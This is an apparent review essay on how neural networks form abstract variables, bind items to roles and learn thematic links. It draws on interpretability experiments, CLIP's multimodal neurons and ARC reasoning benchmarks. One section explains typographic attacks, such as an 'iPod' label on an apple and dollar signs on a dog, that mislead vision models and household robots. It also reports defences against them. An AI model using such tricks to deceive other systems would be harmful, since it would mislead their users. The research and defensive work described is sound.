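| Size of vocabulary, with two rules | 0% with 50 tokens, 5% with 100 | near 100% from 500 tokens |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 5% with two | 95% with ten |
| Share of tokens tied to one role | near 0% when all are tied | 98% when none are |

More variety led to more flips in every case. The first row is the least surprising, because the networks with few examples had memorised them and failed on new puzzles. For the experiment in the last row, Li and Webb reserved some tokens for role A and others for role B throughout training, so a network could solve the puzzles by learning which tokens belong to which role, without learning the rule. Accuracy on new puzzles of the same sort stayed near its maximum however many tokens they reserved, but the flip rate fell from 98% to almost zero as they reserved more.

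Li and Webb then swapped the two sets, so that tokens reserved for role A now filled role B. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, networks that had trained without reserved tokens still did well, but networks that had trained with every token reserved failed. Both would have scored equally high on an ordinary test, although they had learned different concepts. Similarly, a network that reads only stories in which the apple is forbidden could answer every question about them without having a concept of a forbidden thing, which would become apparent when it read a story in which a pear is forbidden.

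Li and Webb measured the flip rates in the last row on puzzles with the roles exchanged. The low figure shows that no role variable kept working on those puzzles, but a network might have had one that worked only for tokens in their usual roles. A large vocabulary can also make up for a lack of variety in roles. With 10,000 tokens, networks passed the test with exchanged roles even when each token had only one role in training.

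What a network has learned can also change while its accuracy stays the same. With a vocabulary of 50, the standard network reached 95% accuracy with a flip rate of zero, and the flip rate rose only after about 6.5 times as much training. A much smaller network with two layers and half a million parameters took longer to solve the puzzle, but its flip rate was already 96% when it did. Li and Webb suggest that the small network lacked the capacity for the statistical shortcut, so it had to learn the rule straight away.

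The design of the network mattered much less than the data. Li and Webb removed several features of the transformer that seemed useful for handling variables, and the flip rate stayed at 90% or above. They also trained a *multilayer perceptron*, an older, simpler network with no attention heads. It receives the whole puzzle as one long vector. Its flip rate reached 100% in all five runs, although it needed about twice as much training as the transformer to solve the puzzle.

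This result is striking, but it is weaker evidence than the 100% figure suggests. A multilayer perceptron has no separate running vector for the third token, so Li and Webb had to add the difference between the averages to its entire internal state. The flips show that the network encodes the rule independently of the words, but not that it attaches a role to any particular item. Li and Webb say it remains an open question how such a network implements the mechanism.

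The puzzle cannot fully separate a role from a rule, even in the transformers, because the third item fills role A exactly when the rule is ABA, so swapping one swaps the other. The transformers also had only some of the heads that Yang and colleagues found. They had symbol abstraction heads in an early layer, but no symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. Instead, they kept the two words of the unfinished example in separate parts of the running vector and, under one of the rules, rotated these parts so that the right word ended up where the output layer would read it. Li and Webb suspect that producing the other heads would require a wider range of rules.

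### Which item goes with which

Stories usually have several items and several roles, and the network has to keep track of which item fills which role. This is the problem of *binding*. Suppose a text says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. A network that stored only the four items, or only the fact that somebody lives somewhere, could not work out where Bob lives.

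Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that language models solve this by adding a matching tag to both members of a pair. They call the tag a *binding ID*. For a person e, a country a and pair number k, the internal states are:

Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

The f terms represent the items, and the b terms are their tags. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose tag matches his.

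If this is right, changing a country's tag should move it from one person to another. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second tags by averaging over 500 samples. To swap the countries' tags, they added this difference to the state for France and subtracted it from the state for Thailand. In LLaMA-30B, a Meta model from 2023, accuracy scored against the original text fell from at least 99% to 3% or less, because the model now put Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping the two people's tags instead had the same effect. Swapping both pairs of tags brought accuracy back to at least 97%, because the people and countries then matched again. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

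The tags are also partly reusable. In a version with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with ones from other tasks. Accuracy was 80% with tags from a task about fruits, 71% with tags from one about coloured shapes, and only 47% with tags from one with short biographies. The task's own tags gave 88%, and guessing would give 33%.

Variety in training matters here too. Li and Webb trained small transformers on a similar task with made-up entities and attributes. Swapping the binding ID changed the answer every time if any token could be either an entity or an attribute during training, but only 44% of the time if each token was always one or the other.

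A binding ID does part of what a role variable does. It is a tag that links Alice to France, but it does not itself specify that Alice is the resident and France the country. It is an index only in the sense network researchers use, meaning a pointer. To represent that Eve ate the apple, a network needs both a tag linking Eve to the apple and some record of which one did the eating.

Models also don't rely on a single system of tags. Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism. Their main experiments involved only two or three pairs. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested longer lists in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. For example, a text says that Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie, and the model has to name the person who loves pie.

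For a short list, a model can find the answer by order. Pie belongs to the second group, so the model retrieves the person in that group. With 20 groups, this method worked well at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of a model's behaviour in the middle, where the model confused neighbouring groups. Models compensated by using the word in the question to look up its partner, or by following a direct pointer to the answer that an earlier layer had found. In one small model, a formula combining all three methods matched the model's answer probabilities with a score of 0.95 out of 1. Order alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than assuming that every group was equally likely. Models differ in this respect from ordinary computer programs with symbolic variables, which find the twelfth entry in a list as reliably as the second.

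### Pointers to places in a picture

Pictures raise the same problem. A red square beside a blue circle has the same colours and shapes as a blue square beside a red circle, and differs only in which colour is bound to which shape. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, studied how Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model, handles this problem. They asked the model to complete a caption that described all but one of several coloured shapes in an image.

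As the model processed the caption, its earlier layers located the objects already mentioned. Heads in layers 18 to 21 then computed the location of the missing object, and heads in layers 21 to 27 used this location to retrieve the object's colour and shape from the matching part of the picture. Assouel and colleagues call the location a *position ID*. It acts as a tag that does not depend on what the object looks like.

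They tested this with pictures of four objects, asking the model for the colour of a named shape. They averaged the difference between the key vectors at two locations over many pictures, then used this average to swap the position IDs of two objects. When they swapped them in the layers that retrieve features, the model gave the other object's colour 93% to 99% of the time, depending on the pair of locations.

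Position IDs also help explain a known weakness of vision-language models, which make more mistakes when objects share colours or shapes. Assouel and colleagues found that position IDs were less distinct in such pictures. On grids of nine objects, accuracy was 99% when the objects were clearly different and 89% when they shared features. On grids of 16, it was 79% and 59%. The researchers then replaced the model's state just before its answer with an average state from the easier pictures with the same target location. This raised accuracy on the harder pictures to 94% and 70%, recovering about half of the loss. They do not know what weakens the position IDs, and they studied only one model.

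Location is a convenient tag for objects because two objects can't occupy the same place, but it is less useful for roles. A guard may stand on the left of one picture and on the right of the next, so a network must recognise the guard from what is happening in the scene.

### Are these symbols like ours?

Yang and colleagues see their results as partly supporting both sides of an old dispute. In 1988, the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought must work on symbols, because anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". Symbol systems guarantee this, which the neural networks of the time did not. Yang and colleagues agree that abstract reasoning needs some form of symbol processing, but they deny that it must be innate, since Llama appears to have learned it.

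Griffiths and colleagues, who include one of the same researchers, reach what looks like almost the opposite conclusion. They consider three abilities that people have long cited as evidence that the human mind uses symbols: combining familiar parts in new ways, producing new sentences, and learning quickly from little data. Networks now show all three to some degree. Even for GPT-2, a model from 2019, about 67% of the sentences it produced had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. If networks can do these things without built-in symbols, then the same abilities in people are no longer good evidence that human minds use symbols.

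The two conclusions are compatible if we separate what problem a system solves from what steps it takes to solve it, as the neuroscientist David Marr did. "Repeat the item that came first" is a correct symbolic description of the ABA puzzle, whatever happens inside the solver. A high score shows only that a network's answers fit this description. The interventions are better evidence about the steps, because researchers change one internal state and predict the wrong answer that should follow. Griffiths and colleagues allow that networks may implement symbolic systems internally, work in an entirely different way, or do something in between, which they think is most likely.

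Work on counting supports the intermediate answer. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) trained several kinds of network on sequences in which the right token depended on a number not given in the sequence. They checked whether the networks' internal states matched the variables of a simple program. Some matched very closely, some only roughly, and some not at all, depending on the network's design and size and on the task. Recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry a summary forward, developed number variables that were graded rather than exact. Shallow transformers learned very different solutions. The network's design hardly mattered for Li and Webb's puzzles, but that result may not extend to tasks such as counting, where a running total is useful.

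Imperfect variables do not by themselves make a network unlike a person. Griffiths and colleagues point out that knowledge of the world interferes with judgments of logical validity in both people and language models. A larger difference is that language models train on trillions of words, whereas estimates for people run from 10 million to 100 million. The networks' mechanisms can also be fragile. One well-known set of attention heads finds the indirect object of a sentence but fails when the syntax changes slightly. I expect a human speaker would still know who received the drink.

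Gawin (2025), in *Relational Schemata in BERT Are Inducible, Not Emergent*, tested whether ordinary training on text organises relations in BERT, a much smaller Google language model from 2018. He took 3,600 pairs of concepts from a public database and sorted them by whether they concerned kinds (a dog is an animal), parts (a wheel is part of a car) or functions (a stove is for cooking). A simple classifier that read BERT's vectors identified the type of relation 79% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Yet pairs of the same type were hardly closer together than other pairs. The correlation between BERT's similarities and a perfect grouping was 0.04. Further training on the classification task raised it to 0.77.

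Gawin concludes that relational schemata do not emerge from ordinary training and that somebody has to induce them. The result is a good reason not to assume that a network sorts its knowledge by relation, but the conclusion goes further than the evidence. Overall similarity depends on everything in a vector, including the topic of the words, and a relation might occupy only a few of the vector's directions. Binding IDs similarly control the answer even though they are only one term in a sum. The classifier's success suggests that BERT's vectors did contain such directions, unless it relied on individual words in both the training and the test pairs. Gawin did not change any internal states, so his study cannot show whether BERT used the information.

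The roles in these experiments are also all very simple. An item fills role A because the same word appears twice, and a network can detect that by matching one token with another. A forbidden thing has no such simple marker, and a story may never use the word "forbidden". Researchers could still try the role swap on this case. In one set of stories, a pupil would give an apple to a teacher, and in another, someone would be told not to touch an apple. The word is the same in both, as "cat" was in the puzzle. If exchanging the average states made a model predict punishment where it had predicted thanks, and if the same vectors also worked for a pear or a locked box, that would be good evidence that the model has a variable for the role.

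## How can links from stories and customs be learned from data?

A network can't learn the link between apples and Eve from apples alone, so it has to learn it from what people have written, said or drawn. Text contains two signals that help. Words that occur together, such as "cow" and "milk", often belong to the same scene, which gives a thematic link. Words that are surrounded by similar words, such as "cow" and "goat", usually name things of the same kind, even if they rarely appear side by side.

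### Two signals in text

The simplest way to find words that belong together is to count how often they share a *window*, a short stretch of text of perhaps ten words. Raw counts favour common words, though, since "the" shares windows with almost everything. *Pointwise mutual information* (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

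PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ]

P(x) is the share of windows that contain the word x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. A value of zero means the two words appear together as often as expected by chance, and each additional bit means they appear together twice as often.

In an invented collection of 1,000 windows, "cow" appears in 100 and "milk" in 80. If the two words occurred independently, they would share about 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.08 = 8 windows. They share 40, five times as many, so their PMI is log₂(5), or about 2.3 bits. "The" shares 90 windows with "cow", but it appears in 900 windows altogether, so 90 is the number expected by chance and its PMI with "cow" is zero.

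Now suppose "goat" occurs in 50 windows and shares 5 of them with "cow". This is also what chance predicts, so by this measure "cow" is no more related to "goat" than to "the". Their similarity appears only when we compare the words that occur with each. Say "cow" occurs 40 times with "milk", 30 times with "barn" and 30 times with "grass", while the counts for "goat" are 20, 15 and 15. The lists (40, 30, 30) and (20, 15, 15) point in the same direction, because one is double the other, so their cosine similarity is 1.

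*Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models* (2026) describes the difference between similarity and relatedness in terms of substitution. Words of the same kind can replace one another in many sentences, whereas thematically related words, such as "doctor" and "hospital", have different roles in the same event. For example, "goat" can replace "cow" in "She milked the cow", but "milk" can't.

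PMI is well suited to stories because it can be high even when a link is rare. If "apple" occurs in 1,000 of a million windows, "Eve" in 100, and both in 20, the PMI is about 7.6 bits, because only 0.1 windows would be expected to contain both by chance. But PMI is unreliable when counts are small. Two words that each occur once, in the same window, score almost 20 bits, even if a misprint brought them together.

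If two things are described with the same nearby words, this could in principle reveal that they play the same role in a story, as well as that they are the same kind of thing. Retellings of Genesis and of Pandora's myth both surround an object with words such as "forbidden", "curiosity" and "punishment". But a single list of counts for the words near "apple" combines the Genesis passages with many more about orchards and pies, which dominate the counts.

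### The signals overlap

In real text, words of the same kind also tend to occur together. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, measured this using WordNet's hierarchy of categories. "Tree" occurs with "plant" more often than with "organism", which is further up. On average, co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between two words in the hierarchy.

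They then asked what this does to word2vec, an older program that turns words into vectors. Its vectors depend on a table with an entry for every pair of words:

M(x, y) = [P(x, y) − P(x) P(y)] / ½[P(x, y) + P(x) P(y)]

This measure is close to PMI (in natural logarithms) for pairs that meet about as often as chance predicts, but it can never exceed 2, which limits the influence of outlier pairs. For the invented example of cow and milk, it gives 1.33. Word2vec in effect finds the strongest patterns in the table, known as its eigenvectors, and uses each word's place in each pattern as one coordinate. It keeps far fewer patterns than there are words, so it cannot store every entry separately, and words with similar rows tend to get similar vectors. This compression makes the vectors reflect shared surroundings, even though the table records only which words occur together.

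Nava and Wyart proved that if the entries depended only on distance in the hierarchy, the strongest patterns would separate broad branches and weaker ones would separate finer branches. In a small tree of organisms, the strongest pattern separates animals from plants, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. The researchers found this order in word2vec's vectors and, to a striking degree, in those of Gemma 2B, a Google language model. A hierarchy inside a model is therefore weak evidence that the model has a special mechanism for categories.

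However, the theory works with averages. Cows and milk are far apart in WordNet but often appear together in text, so the proof has to treat their link as a fluctuation around the average and set it aside. The theory therefore leaves out the links that matter most for stories.

### What next-word prediction does with them

A language model predicts the next word much as an image classifier predicts a class. It has a list of weights for each word in its vocabulary, and it uses its current running vector where the classifier uses the picture's vector. After "the farmer milked the", both "cow" and "goat" are good guesses, so training moves the weights for both words towards similar running vectors, and therefore towards each other. After "the cow gives", the best guess is "milk", so training adjusts the network until reading "cow" in this context produces a running vector that points towards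 the weights for "milk", which need not be like the weights for "cow".

Shared contexts mostly shape which words have similar output weights, while co-occurrence mostly shapes which words a model predicts from a given text. Nava and Wyart examined Gemma's output weights, where one would expect to find words grouped by kind. In practice, the two effects are not cleanly separated, partly because many models, including Gemma, use the same vectors to represent input words and to predict output words.

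The running vector also has an advantage over any table of single words, which is that the network computes it from the whole preceding text. "Apple" can therefore lead to "pie" in a recipe and to "serpent" in a sermon, and the pies no longer drown out Genesis. (Whether this connects the word to any actual apple is a separate question.)

### Testing with thematic foils

Many standard tests cannot show which of the two signals a model has learned. According to *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models*, the WordSim-353 and MEN collections measure a broad relatedness that includes both, while SimLex-999 isolates similarity in kind. A model could do well on the first two by matching cows with either goats or milk.

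One remedy is to test the two kinds of partner against each other. Ku and Pierrehumbert (2026) did this in *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling*, using 68 words that children learn early. For the target "cow", for example, the options were another animal, a *thematic foil* ("milk") and an unrelated word. They averaged the model's vectors for each word over up to 30 excerpts from conversations with children and recorded which option was closest to the target by cosine similarity.

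They trained small versions of BERT from scratch on 10 million or 100 million words. One version read ordinary spelling. The others read a stream of speech sounds without spaces, which was plain, marked for phrase breaks, or marked for both phrase breaks and rising or falling intonation. The table shows how often the word of the same kind beat each competitor. Guessing would give 50%.

| What the model read | Beat the thematic foil (10M / 100M words) | Beat the unrelated word (10M / 100M words) |
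|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spelling | 54% / 57% | 69% / 86% |
| Speech sounds | 56% / 58% | 61% / 74% |
| Sounds and phrase breaks | 49% / 54% | 60% / 70% |
| Sounds, breaks and intonation | 61% / 61% | 67% / 75% |

The model trained on ordinary spelling usually placed a cow closer to another animal than to an unrelated thing, but it did only slightly better than chance at placing the cow closer to the animal than to milk. Using ten times as much text and a larger network improved the first result by 17 percentage points and the second by three. We would expect this if more text strengthens both the cow's link to other animals and its link to milk.

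Ku and Pierrehumbert conclude that intonation helps models organise words by category, but the evidence is thin. The 300 trials used only about 30 target words, and each model was trained once, so a lead of a few points could easily be due to chance. The finding that thematic foils are generally difficult is more convincing because it holds for all eight models.

Choosing "milk" is not necessarily a failure. Goldwater and Markman's participants also preferred the thematic partner until a new noun or a comparison drew their attention to the role. The test shows that one similarity score mixes two kinds of link. It does not show whether the network could separate them if a task required it.

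### Learning from what happens close together

The same approach can work without words. An animal that slips on wet stairs may connect the stairs with the fall because one came just before the other, although they look nothing alike. In *Predictive Associative Memory*, Dury (2026) tested whether a network could learn such links from a simulated stream of experience.

The simulation had 20 rooms containing objects. A simulated agent moved between the rooms in 500 walks of 100 steps each. Each step produced a stored state, a vector of 128 numbers that depended on the room and its objects, for a total of 50,000 states. Two states counted as associates if they occurred within five steps of each other in the same walk. Vectors from the same room were close together and those from different rooms were far apart, so walking through a door created associates that did not resemble each other.

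Dury trained a network with about 2.4 million parameters to take one state and output a point near its associates. The training was contrastive, like CLIP's, but used true associates in place of matching captions. The program looked up the stored states closest to the output to recall something.

The closest one was a true associate 97% of the time. The 20 closest included, on average, 42% of a state's associates from other rooms, whereas a search by cosine similarity found none. The network also did better within a single room, where everything looks alike. In 85% of cases, it ranked a true associate above a state that had never occurred near the query, compared with 73% for cosine similarity. When Dury shuffled the order of steps within each walk, recall across rooms fell from 42% to about 4%, so the network depended on timing.

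The zero for cosine similarity is less impressive than it sounds because the simulation guarantees that a search by resemblance fails. It has 50,000 states in 20 well-separated rooms, or about 2,500 per room on average, so the 20 states most similar to a given state will almost always come from its own room.

The network's results on states it had not practised on were more informative. Dury never used 20% of the states as starting points in training, though they could still appear as associates of other states. Recall across rooms was zero from these states, compared with 51% from the rest. In another test, he withheld some of the associations themselves, and the network recalled only 2% of those.

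Dury regards this as correct behaviour, because a memory should not contain events that never happened. That is reasonable for a memory of particular episodes, but a concept has to apply to new cases. The network had learned pairs, as Lana did with her lexigrams. A list of which states occurred within five steps of each other would have reproduced those pairs perfectly.

Dury also hoped that the network could link two things that never occurred together through a third that occurred with both. Dury couldn't test this because no state in one walk was associated with a state in another. Text can provide such links. Eve and Newton don't appear in the same story, but the word "apple" appears in both of their stories, so a learner can link them through that word.

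### From neighbouring passages to plots

In a more ambitious follow-up, *From Topic to Transition Structure*, Dury (2026) applied the method to 9,766 texts from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly older books. The texts included novels, plays, poetry, essays and religious works. He cut them into about 25 million overlapping passages of 50 tokens and used an existing model, BGE, to turn each passage into a vector. He then trained a second network to bring together passages that occurred within 15 places of each other in the same book, using 373 million such pairs.

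The network had only 29 million parameters, but by the end of training it could pick a passage's true neighbour out of 512 candidates 43% of the time. Dury argues that a network this small could not memorise so many pairs and had to learn patterns that recur across books. For example, thousands of books contain a departure, with similar kinds of passage before and after it. Two departures might then get similar vectors even if one is from a Western and the other from a Jane Austen novel. This is the same shared-surroundings signal, with passages in place of words.

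When Dury sorted the new vectors into 100 clusters, one drew on 5,088 books and seemed to contain confrontations and negotiations, from diplomatic talks to drawing-room arguments. BGE's own vectors tended to group passages by subject, such as money or the sea. He also ran five novels from outside the training set through the network without further training. In *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 78% of the passages fell into five clusters, compared with 32% for BGE. The Mad Hatter's tea party and the Queen's croquet game fell into the same cluster, labelled "games and rituals with arbitrary rules".

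If this holds up, it is much closer to what a story concept requires than the simulated rooms were. The folklorist Vladimir Propp listed 31 functions that recur in Russian fairy tales. Two of them, a prohibition and its violation, form the plot of Eve and the apple. A network that found such functions without labels would have learned something about stories that doesn't depend on the particular objects in them.

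The evidence that the clusters represent narrative functions is weak. A language model wrote the labels after reading sample passages, and no human readers checked them in a formal test. Some of the finer clusters look more like subjects or styles, such as cats, sailors' dialect and the Franco-Prussian War. The clusters' spread across many books is also weak evidence. At 100 clusters, they averaged 4,508 books each, but clusters from an untrained network with random weights averaged 8,553.

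The choice of training pairs may also explain why *Alice* is concentrated in a few clusters. Both members of each pair came from the same book, so training rewarded the network for detecting anything that stays constant within a book, including period, narrator and prose style. A novel with a uniform style would then fall into a few clusters regardless of its plot. The comparison with BGE was also uneven, because Dury built the BGE clusters from about 2,000 books and his network's from nearly 10,000. When he used the same 2,000 books for both, his network's clusters were narrower, with 1,121 books each compared with 1,905 for BGE.

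Human readers who haven't seen the clusters could settle part of this by judging whether pairs of passages serve the same function in their stories. The pairs should include passages that are similar in style but different in function, and vice versa. Both papers are early work by one independent researcher, and the results in the second come from single training runs. Other groups need to replicate them before anyone relies on the claim that such categories transfer to new books. Dury has released the code for both papers, which should make replication easier.

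### Captions as a bridge from pictures to stories

An image model can learn links from stories and customs through captions. CLIP is trained to match pictures with their captions, so it has to connect what a picture shows with what people say about it. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) looked for the effects of this training in individual units, each of which contributes one number to a layer's output. They collected the pictures that activated each unit most strongly and generated new pictures to maximise its activity.

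One unit responded to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him, a picture of the written word "spider", and actual spiders, whose main similarity to him is the name. Another unit responded to crosses, crowns of thorns, paintings of Jesus and his written name. By contrast, an older classifier's unit for people responded to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings or text.

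Goh and colleagues explain this by noting that captioning a photograph can take more than listing the visible objects. Someone who captions a photograph of a stadium, for example, has to recognise the sport and perhaps the players. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* calls the result "inverse grounding". Language gave a vision model more abstract features, whereas researchers usually hope that pictures will connect language to the world.

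These features are mostly thematic. A unit for Barack Obama also responded to Michelle Obama, though more weakly, and a unit for morning responded to breakfast. The researchers labelled about 650 pictures by hand to study one unit in detail. More than 90% of the pictures that activated it very strongly were related to Donald Trump, while pictures of close associates such as Mike Pence activated it less. Goh and colleagues warn against reading too much into the term "concept neurons" and compare the units to topics in a text. A unit that responds to both Spider-Man and his enemies does not encode which of them is the hero.

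Not every concept has its own unit. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a post about the same research, notes that CLIP could often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, even though the researchers found no unit for the city. The information was presumably spread over many units.

### The apple labelled "iPod"

The same ability to read caused a well-known mistake. When OpenAI's researchers taped a paper label with "iPod" written on it to an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Gizmodo reported that CLIP's confidence score for this answer was higher than its score for the apple without the label.

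Writing "iPod" on a picture can make CLIP misclassify it even when the object shown, unlike an apple, has no link to the company that makes iPods. When the researchers wrote "iPod" eight times across a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. They also got it to classify a dog as a piggy bank by adding dollar signs, which activated a unit that responds to money.

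CLIP classifies a picture by comparing its vector with the vectors of possible descriptions. Words in a photograph, such as those on a shop sign or book cover, are often good clues to the caption, so training rewards the network for reading them. People also read a label on an apple, but they understand that somebody has stuck a word onto a fruit and that the word is, in Peirce's terms, a symbol for something else. CLIP's single vector for the picture blends the apple and the word, and its training didn't require it to identify which one was the object.

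Later models still make this mistake. *SCAM* (2025) tested models on photographs of objects beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. Both CLIP-style encoders and vision-language models lost significant accuracy. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which studies the same problem in household robots, reports that the 99 models in that test lost 26% on average. It also cites work that traced the effect to particular attention heads in the later layers of CLIP's image encoder, and notes that the weakness persists across model sizes. The test dates from April 2025, so the figure may not hold for today's strongest models.

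Researchers are trying several remedies. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) proposes a way to find the parts of a network that respond to writing and reduce their influence without retraining. Its experiments cover five sizes of CLIP and several vision-language models.

*Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) presents an encoder that receives an instruction along with the picture. Adding "Ignoring text, what is the object?" made it significantly more accurate on pictures with misleading labels, while other instructions made it represent the writing instead. The same picture can thus get different vectors for different purposes, which ordinary encoders do not allow. Such an encoder might place a painted apple near a pear or near Eve, depending on the question, if its training included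 questions about stories.

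## How well do current models grasp analogies, stories and cultural symbols?

The strongest models can now work out the rule behind a set of examples about as well as people can, at least in puzzles made of coloured grids. Their grasp of stories and cultural symbols is harder to judge because people have written so much about both. When a model says that two stories share a plot, it may have worked this out or it may be repeating a comparison from its training text, and we can't tell which from the answer.

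### Rules in coloured grids

The best-known puzzles of this kind come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the software engineer François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a change. For example, the top and bottom objects might disappear, whatever their shape or colour. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and the answer counts only if every cell is right.

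ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set of these puzzles. OpenAI reports that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scores 95.0% on it. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the yearly ARC competition, at least two untrained members of the public solved each puzzle. Up to ten people tried each one and some may have failed, so an average person might not score 100%.

ARC-AGI-3 uses small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, software that runs every company's model under the same conditions and lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between steps. In another run with the second harness, Astra scored 98.6% and took fewer actions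 than the median successful human player on 96% of levels.

The gap between the scores suggests that Astra had more trouble keeping track of what it had found than finding it. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence, because the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and goals. But the results are evidence that current models can induce a rule from unfamiliar material. Astra is unlikely to have relied on recall, since the games were new to it, although practice on similar games may have helped.

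### Using a rule more than once

A solver that has grasped a rule should be able to do more with it than fill in one grid. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested this on 400 older ARC puzzles with five models that preceded Astra, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. For each puzzle, the model had to write a program for the rule, tell valid pairs of grids from corrupted ones, invent a new valid pair, repair a corrupted pair, and work back from an output grid to a possible input.

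On the ordinary test, the three models named above got 84% to 89% of the grids right, and the other two got 63% and 73%. But the five models passed all five new tests on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles. On 50 new handmade puzzles, that rate fell to 1% to 8%.

Part of this drop comes from requiring a solver to pass all five tests. A solver that passed each test 85% of the time would pass all five only 44% of the time if the results were independent. On the older puzzles, the models passed all five 7 to 19 percentage points more often than independence would predict. The models mostly ran at low reasoning effort. No group of people took the same five tests, so we don't know how far human scores would fall.

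Each test also ran in a fresh conversation, so the model had to work out the rule again every time. A failure may therefore mean that it missed the rule that time, rather than that it found the rule but couldn't use it. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were in both sets. Beger and colleagues examined this inconsistency by retesting GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles it had fully passed. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given the five different tests once each, and in 20.2% when given a single test five times. So most of the unreliability appears even when the test stays the same.

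They also report that when a model had written a correct program but failed another test, the program's output differed from the model's answer about four times out of five. This is not very surprising, because a correct program's output should differ from a wrong answer.

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) found that models with public weights were similarly unreliable. They built 1,600 new puzzles around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", with ten test grids per puzzle. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%.

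Qwen did well on rules about position (83% for "center") and badly on rules that required comparing objects (36% for "same and different" and 33% for "count"). The ABA puzzles in the previous sections also depend on sameness, but the network only has to match one word with another. In a grid, a model has to pick out two shapes before it can compare them.

The language models averaged 54% on an older, public set of puzzles and 31% on the new set, which covers the same concepts. Mondorf and colleagues cannot rule out that the models had seen the older puzzles in training. The new puzzles may also be harder. Those about counting, for example, show the count in an unusual way. A fair test of whether the models were recalling the older puzzles would compare old and new puzzles that people find equally difficult.

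### The right answer from another rule

A model can also produce the right grid using a rule that nobody intended. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to state the rule they had used on each of 480 simple puzzles. Team members then judged whether each rule captured the intended idea, fitted the examples in some other way, or was wrong.

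In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row, and one person wrote that as the rule. Claude's rule was to find the values that appear least often, sort them and take the second smallest. This happened to produce the right grid, but it depends on the arbitrary digits that stand for the colours in the text version of the puzzle.

With text input and medium effort, o3 got 76% to 77% of the grids right, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, versus about 7% for people. The comparison is slightly uneven because people saw coloured pictures, with no digits to mislead them, and about 19% of their rules for correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify.

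The rule a model states might also differ from what the model actually did. But in over 90% of the cases the team examined, the grid matched the rule, so the rules are at least a good guide to the answers.

When the models were given pictures instead of text, the accuracy of their grids fell sharply, but the accuracy of their rules fell less. With programming tools, o3 produced the right grid for 29% of the puzzles and stated the intended rule for 40%. For Gemini, the figures were 6% and 24%. Scoring only the grids in these cases underestimates how often the models worked out the rule.

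The same team ran a simple test for recall by replacing the digits 0 to 9 with symbols such as "!" and "?", which leaves the puzzles and their rules unchanged. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell substantially on both ARC-AGI-1, the original set, and ARC-AGI-2. Beger and colleagues take this as a sign that training on ARC puzzles had fitted the model to the usual notation. The test was preliminary, and models may simply handle digits better than punctuation. Repeating it with Astra would still be worthwhile, to see how much of the 95.0% depends on familiar notation.

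An earlier dispute over letter puzzles took a similar course. In a typical puzzle, "abc" changes to "abd", and the solver must work out what "ijk" should change to. In 2023, Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-3 solved such puzzles as well as people did. Two other groups then found that GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse on altered versions that people found no harder. Those models are now far out of date, but altering the puzzles is still a useful test, because a solver that has the idea of "the next letter" can apply it to a shuffled alphabet, whereas one that relies on familiar sequences cannot.

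### Stories that share a moral

Stories, unlike grids, rarely have an exact right answer, so *ARN* (Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues, 2023) uses short stories that people had written to illustrate proverbs. It counts two stories as analogous if they illustrate the same proverb. Each item has a base story, an analogous story and a wrong alternative. Either of the last two may resemble the base story on the surface, in its characters, actions or setting.

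In one item, Johnny is stressed by too many projects and too little time, but he keeps working as hard as he can until his boss notices and offers him a raise. One candidate story is also about trouble at work, but it ends in rejection. The other is about a couple who go through a break-up and other hardships, and whose second anniversary is tomorrow. The couple's story is the right answer because, as in Johnny's story, effort in hard times is rewarded.

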